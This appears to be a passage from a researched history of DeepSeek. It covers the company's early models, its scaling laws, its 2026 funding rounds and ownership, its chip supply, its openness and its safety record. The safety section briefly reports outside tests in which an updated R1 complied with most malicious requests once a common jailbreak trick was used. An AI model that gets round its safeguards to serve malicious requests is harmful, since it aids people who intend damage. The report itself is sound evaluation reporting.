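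Liang later described the company's beginnings as much poorer, saying that DeepSeek started without much money, many GPUs or any reputation. The remark comes from a transcript of his May 2026 meeting with investors, in 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, but *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in the company vouched for it. Liang's description is misleading for a start-up with access to about 10,000 A100s, though it may be fair if he was comparing DeepSeek with Baidu or Alibaba. He had been much more confident about his resources in 2023.

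### The first models

DeepSeek released DeepSeek Coder on 2 November 2023 and DeepSeek LLM on 29 November, less than five months after its incorporation. High-Flyer's research had mostly concerned share prices and its cluster, while the new models were unrelated to finance. DeepSeek let anyone download them and use them commercially under certain conditions. It published papers on its methods in January 2024 but did not release the training data.

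DeepSeek Coder was a family of models for writing computer code, with between 1.3 billion and 33 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues trained them from scratch on 2 trillion tokens: 87% code in 87 programming languages, 10% English text related to code, and 3% Chinese text. Earlier coding models had mostly learned from single files. Guo and colleagues arranged the files in each project by their dependencies, so that a function's definition would come before its use in other files. They also removed passages from the middle of some files and trained the models to fill them in, as a code autocomplete tool must do.

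The largest model solved 56.1% of the Python problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, compared with 48.2% for Meta's similarly sized Code Llama. After further training to follow instructions, it reached 79.3%. That was slightly better than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, but worse than GPT-4, which scored 84.1%.

DeepSeek LLM was the general model, in sizes of 7 billion and 67 billion parameters. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2024, *DeepSeek LLM*) took most of its design from Llama, Meta's open-weight model, but made the larger version deeper, with 95 layers compared with 80 in Llama 2 70B. They also reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the parameters, in steps instead of along a smooth curve, so that they could continue from an earlier stage of training when they had more data. The models were trained on 2 trillion tokens,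 mainly Chinese and English. Searching for duplicates across 91 collections of web pages at once eliminated 89.8% of the documents, compared with 22.2% when searching a single collection.

The more original part of the paper is a study of scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model will improve as its developers spend more computing power. A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. Bi and colleagues chose eight budgets between 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10²⁰ operations, tried about ten ways of dividing each, and recorded which division gave the lowest prediction error. If C is the budget, M the number of operations per token (their measure of model size) and D the number of tokens, then C = M × D, and the best choices were

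M = 0.1715 × C^0.5243 and D = 5.8316 × C^0.4757.

With ten times the computing power, a developer should make the model about 3.3 times larger and use about 3 times as much text. The curve from these small experiments predicted the error of the two full models fairly accurately, even though the full models used up to a few thousand times as much computing power. This helps a laboratory with limited hardware, which can test ideas on a small scale before committing to a large run.

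The best division also depended on the data. The exponent for model size was 0.450 on an older version of DeepSeek's own data, 0.524 on the newer version, and 0.578 on a smaller, more carefully selected public collection. Bi and colleagues concluded that with better data, developers should put more of any extra computing power into a larger model, and suggested that this might explain why OpenAI and DeepMind had published such different scaling laws. The idea is plausible, but three datasets are weak evidence for a general rule.

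Bi and colleagues reported these results for the 67-billion-parameter model before any training as a chatbot:

| Test | DeepSeek LLM 67B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge, English) | 71.3 | 69.0 |
| C-Eval (general knowledge, Chinese) | 66.1 | 51.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 63.4 | 58.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.7 | 28.7 |

The advantage over Llama was small in English and large in Chinese, which Meta had barely included in the training data. The chatbot version did better than GPT-3.5 on open-ended questions. These results were a strong start for a new company but fell well short of GPT-4, which Liang had set out to reproduce.

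Borrowing Llama's design was a sensible way to begin because it let a new team concentrate on data and training. In July 2024 Liang told Yu that copying Llama was reasonable for a company that wanted a product quickly, but that DeepSeek was aiming for AGI and needed new designs that could do more with limited resources.

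## How the founding arrangement fared from 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 High-Flyer was still paying for DeepSeek, and Liang seemed content with that. When Yu asked about press reports that High-Flyer would spin the company off and list it, Liang said he had no plans to raise money in the short term. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, adding that the problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips to China. Less than two years later DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan, and by November 2026 it had raised about 100 billion more.

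### Outside money

A single hedge fund is a risky backer. According to Bloomberg, High-Flyer closed its market-neutral products in October 2024 after a surge in Chinese shares hurt them. It recovered in 2025 with a return of 56.6%, the second best among Chinese quantitative funds, and managed about $10 billion at the end of that year. If it kept a fifth of its clients' gains, a common hedge fund fee, it would have earned roughly $700 million, or 5 billion yuan, before costs. That would pay for a sizeable laboratory, but it is only a tenth of DeepSeek's first outside funding round.

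That round almost certainly closed in June 2026, though sources disagree. The Low Down, a newsletter, gives May, which may be when investors had subscribed for the full amount. But on 22 May TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) still described a round in progress, with a target of 70 billion yuan. The Next Web reported the closing on 16 June, and Li (2026) reported it a day later in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*.

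Liang was the largest investor, with 20 billion yuan. According to a Chinese article that Sinocism (2026) translated, Tencent put in 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital 3 billion each. The state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund added 1 billion. These sums come to 45 billion, so the list is probably incomplete. It omits Alibaba and the state chip fund known as the Big Fund, both of which TMTPOST had expected to take leading roles.

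In a four-hour online meeting in May, Liang had told investors why he wanted the money. An unconfirmed transcript of the meeting leaked in July. In June, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) had cited a source who said Liang had told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent, and Liang says much the same in the transcript.

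In the version on Gelonghui, Liang called a stable team DeepSeek's only core interest and losing people the greatest risk. He thought the round had largely removed this risk by giving staff valuable share options. He wanted to spend the money on chips and said he would be delighted to use it all within six months, but he did not expect to find enough chips at reasonable prices. His 2024 answer was therefore still partly true, since chips were harder to get than money. But he also said that even the full 50 billion yuan would not pay for a model as large as the biggest American ones, so money had become a problem too.

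The article in Sinocism says that the round broke Liang's principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization". That seems too strong, because he had approached venture capital firms in 2023, and when he ruled out raising money in 2024, it was only for the short term.

DeepSeek was discussing a second round within weeks. In late July it told some investors that they would sign agreements later than they had expected, partly because the leak had frustrated Liang, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune. After a short pause, DeepSeek raised its target from 50 billion yuan to 100 billion and finally to about 105.5 billion, according to earlier reports cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The press reported the deal in October, and 31 investors appeared in company records on 19 November, according to 智东西's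 *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). They include China Mobile, China Telecom, the social network Xiaohongshu and the appliance maker Midea.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Date | mid-June 2026 | October to November 2026 |
| Amount | about 51 billion yuan | 100 to 105.5 billion yuan |
| Reported value of DeepSeek afterwards | $52 billion to $59 billion | about $92 billion |
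| Largest outside investors | Tencent, then CATL | Tencent and CATL, equally |
| Liang's stake afterwards | 81.65% | 67.42% |

DeepSeek has not announced the size of the second round, but the records allow a good estimate. Tencent and CATL each supplied 9.57% of the capital in the investors' joint partnership, China Mobile and Citic Securities 7.65% each, and Monolith Capital 7.17%. These shares fit payments of exactly 10, 8 and 7.5 billion yuan, which would put the partnership's total at 104.5 billion.

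Bloomberg reported in July that DeepSeek was preparing to file for a stock-market listing as early as 2026 and might list in 2027. In August, ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reported that Liang had postponed these plans after the leak.

### Ownership and control

Liang's stake fell from 81.65% in June to 67.42% in November, but he does not seem to have sold anything. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) gives DeepSeek's registered capital as 16.447 million yuan before the second round and 19.919 million after it. His holding was the same both times:

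81.65% × 16.447 million ≈ 67.42% × 19.919 million ≈ 13.43 million yuan.

His 84.3% of the original 10 million in capital was 8.43 million. He gained the other 5 million in April 2026, when he put in his own money and the capital rose to 15 million. This briefly raised his stake to about 89.5%, before the outside investors put money in.

These figures also help resolve the conflicting valuations of the first round. Jiang gives about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion), while the newsletter writer Linas gives about $52 billion, based on a regulatory filing that Caixin found. The round added 1.447 million yuan of registered capital, or 8.8% of the new total. If outsiders paid about 31 billion yuan for that stake, the whole company was worth about 350 billion yuan, or $52 billion, which matches the filing.

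On this reading, Liang's 20 billion yuan bought none of the shares issued in June. The records do not show whether he paid it for his April shares, at about a fifth of the price per share that the outsiders paid, or gave it to DeepSeek without receiving new shares.

Liang can direct the votes of more than 99% of DeepSeek's registered capital, a much larger share than he owns. The outside investors hold their shares through two partnerships, one for each round. Liang owns 99% of Hangzhou Chengce (杭州程策), the company that manages both. He also controls Ningbo Cheng'en, the partnership he shares with colleagues from High-Flyer, and holds about a quarter of DeepSeek in his own name. Investors may have negotiated other rights, such as a veto over a sale, but their contracts are not public.

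None of these shareholders is a High-Flyer company. *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026) describes High-Flyer as the fund that paid for DeepSeek's launch, which is the safest description of its role. It is unclear what High-Flyer still supplies. Liang's 20 billion yuan probably came largely from his years in the fund business, though no source traces the money. He told investors that he now spends most of his energy on DeepSeek.

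### From A100s to Huawei chips

DeepSeek soon needed more than Fire-Flyer 2. In July 2024 Liang estimated that the best Chinese laboratories used four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed this gap equally to the design and training of their models and to less efficient use of data. DeepSeek tried to make up for it with better designs. Its V2 model had a new attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates each word to the words before it. According to Yu, this mechanism used 5% to 13% as much memory as the usual kind.

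Baptista reports that DeepSeek declared only H800s and the similarly weakened H20s for V2 and its successor, V3. The V3 paper, from December 2024, lists 2,048 H800s, but that is the number used for one training run and is little evidence of how many chips the company had.

Others thought DeepSeek had far more GPUs. The English introduction to Yu's 2024 interview cites the chip analyst Dylan Patel's "best guess" of over 50,000 Hopper GPUs. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said on television that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s and was hiding them because they violated export controls. Baptista notes that Wang gave no evidence, and DeepSeek did not respond.

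The two claims differ because Hopper is a generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until late 2023 and the H20 for longer, so a company could have bought many Hopper chips without breaking any rule. An H20's peak training speed is also only about 15% of an H100's.

Liang gave investors a much lower figure in May 2026. He said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. If so, it had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 at the start of the year, and Wang's number was far too high. Liang was raising money to buy chips, so he had a reason to stress how few he had. But the investors could ask to inspect the company's accounts, so his figure is probably better evidence than a rival's remark or an analyst's guess.

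The suspicion of a breach has more support. Liang said that large internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "buy some non-compliant cards" (买一些不合规的卡). He did not say which rules he meant or whether DeepSeek had already bought any. He was probably referring to American export controls, though Chinese authorities have also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's products.

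Huawei had allotted DeepSeek about 16,000 of its new Ascend 950 chips. Liang estimated that four of them did the work of one current Nvidia chip, and said DeepSeek had ordered them mainly to help Huawei build up its software. DeepSeek was rewriting its own GPU programs in TileLang, a programming language that makes them easier to move between brands of chip but 1% or 2% slower. High-Flyer had taken a similar approach with Fire-Flyer 2, replacing Nvidia's communication library with its own.

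In September 2026 Bloomberg reported a much larger plan, for a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips. By Liang's conversion, these would equal about 40,000 of Nvidia's best chips. He had estimated that DeepSeek would need 200,000 Huawei chips to train a model as large as the biggest American ones, which he thought used about 800 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek's models used tens of billions. The planned centre would bring DeepSeek close to the scale it needed, if Huawei can deliver the chips.

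### AGI and restraint

Liang's goal in 2026 was still AGI. He told investors that without robots, AGI should be able to develop the next version of itself, and that with robots, it should be able to build the next robot. This is clearer than anything he said in 2023, though it is still not a test anyone could apply.

Liang thought the main ability models lacked was continual learning. After two months getting to know a company, a new employee understands an instruction such as "call Xiao Wang over", but a model has to be told each time who Wang is and where to find him. Liang expected researchers to solve this problem first, after which models would improve themselves and then help develop robots. He admitted that nobody had yet found a method that worked well.

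The plan still centred on language. Liang saw no limit yet to what larger language models could do, and considered images a useful component. In 2023 he had planned to add vision after language, and DeepSeek added it in September 2026 with V4.1-Flash. He excluded video generation, which he considered good business but irrelevant to intelligence.

Liang's case for the project had changed more than its goal. In 2023 he could not find a commercial reason for it. By 2026 he had no doubt that AGI would be enormously valuable. He presented "restraint" as the way to achieve AGI, a theme that Feng (2026) also emphasises. He argued that a company hoping to take 5% of the world's income will lose to one satisfied with 1%, which will lose to one that accepts 0.1%, and so on until the share is too small to live on.

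This argument depends on several companies having similar models, so that customers can switch to the cheapest. Liang expected the models to be similar, and thought the lasting differences would be cost, timing and user experience. But he also expected AI to speed up AI research. If it does, the first company with a self-improving model might extend its lead, and competition would no longer force it to accept a small share.

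### Openness and products

DeepSeek has largely kept its promise of openness. It released its 2023 models under its own licence, which set conditions on their use. According to ChinaTalk, it has released all its models since R1, in January 2025, under the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets anyone use, change and sell the work. But an early version of R1 was available only through DeepSeek's own services, and the company does not release its training data.

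In July 2024 Liang told Yu that DeepSeek would not become closed-source. He was a little more cautious in 2026. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that the company is "likely" to keep its most advanced models open, and he puts it the same way in the transcript. He added that customers get the same model DeepSeek gives away.

Liang also explained how a company can make money from a model that anyone can download. DeepSeek charges other businesses to use its models over the internet, at a price that lets a server pay for itself in ten months. A server that lasts five years would then earn six times its cost. Liang believed competitors could not run the same models cheaply enough to undercut this price. If DeepSeek tried to earn a hundred times its costs, competitors could undercut it, and releasing its models openly would then reduce its income.

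So openness depends on DeepSeek remaining unusually efficient. If a large cloud company learned to run the models just as cheaply, DeepSeek would have to accept lower earnings or release less of its work. "Restraint" also overstates how modest these prices are. One person at the meeting said that paying off a server in ten months was too profitable. Liang agreed that he could charge less, but said it would hardly increase demand. He believed he could also double the price without losing many customers.

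DeepSeek still puts research before products. Its chatbot became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States in January 2025, but Liang told investors that the company at one point had not wanted to keep supporting its users. It ran its paid service without sales staff or customer support. Liang tried to keep assigned work below half of his employees' time so they could spend the rest exploring their own ideas.

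The business has grown anyway. In February 2025 DeepSeek published figures for one day's use of its models, showing income of $562,027 and a profit of 545% over server costs. DeepSeek called the income theoretical because much of the use was free or discounted, though ChinaTalk treats it as actual earnings. In 2026 Liang thought sales to businesses could reach several hundred million dollars a year, and that a billion would cover all of DeepSeek's costs.

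His immediate priority was coding agents, programs that carry out software tasks on their own. In August DeepSeek released free software for building and running agents, which is closer to an application than anything he described in 2023. But he regarded agents as a step towards AGI, and gave a lower priority to specialised agents for finance or medicine.

### Safety

ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting. Liang said the goal was a model that develops its own successor, but he did not discuss how people would check or stop it. He had said nothing about the dangers in 2023 either, when AGI seemed much further away.

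In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed the voluntary AI Safety Commitments of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which include testing models for risks. DeepSeek did not sign the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments announced in Seoul in May 2024, although its Chinese competitor Zhipu did.

In September 2025 *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper with a safety evaluation. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and considerably better with an additional system that screens risky conversations. The moderate rating is more relevant to an open-weight release, because people who download the model can run it without that system.

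Outside tests have been less favourable. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, reported in September 2025 that an updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. In October 2026 Reuters reported that independent tests had found safety gaps in a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek does not seem to have published a rule for when it would withhold a model as too dangerous, and Liang's commitment to openness would make such a rule more important.

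### The "side project" description

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when the success of R1 set off a fall in American technology shares. Many accounts then presented the company as something Liang did in his spare time. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup* (Ma, 2025) says in its headline that the company "began as a hobby", and the online profile *Liang Wenfeng* describes it as "more like a side project".

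The description is partly true, and it fits High-Flyer's AI research before 2023 fairly well. High-Flyer's main business was trading, Liang had bought GPUs partly out of curiosity, and the first models could have run on the fund's spare capacity.

The description does not suit DeepSeek. High-Flyer publicly promised to concentrate its resources on the new group, which soon had its own company and full-time researchers. By July 2024, according to Yu, Liang was reading papers, writing code and joining group discussions every day. The description also makes DeepSeek's results seem more surprising than they were, because it leaves out one of China's largest private stocks of GPUs and several years of work on the software to run them. It became plainly wrong after Liang invested 20 billion yuan of his own money.

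The US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence to remove AI from their agencies' devices if DeepSeek developed it or High-Flyer owns it. The ban also covers contractors' devices. Officials can permit exceptions for research, training and evaluation, and for national security work such as counterterrorism. Because the act names DeepSeek separately, the ban on its AI does not depend on High-Flyer's ownership, so the arrival of outside shareholders does not lift it. The reference to High-Flyer extends the ban to any other AI that the fund may own.
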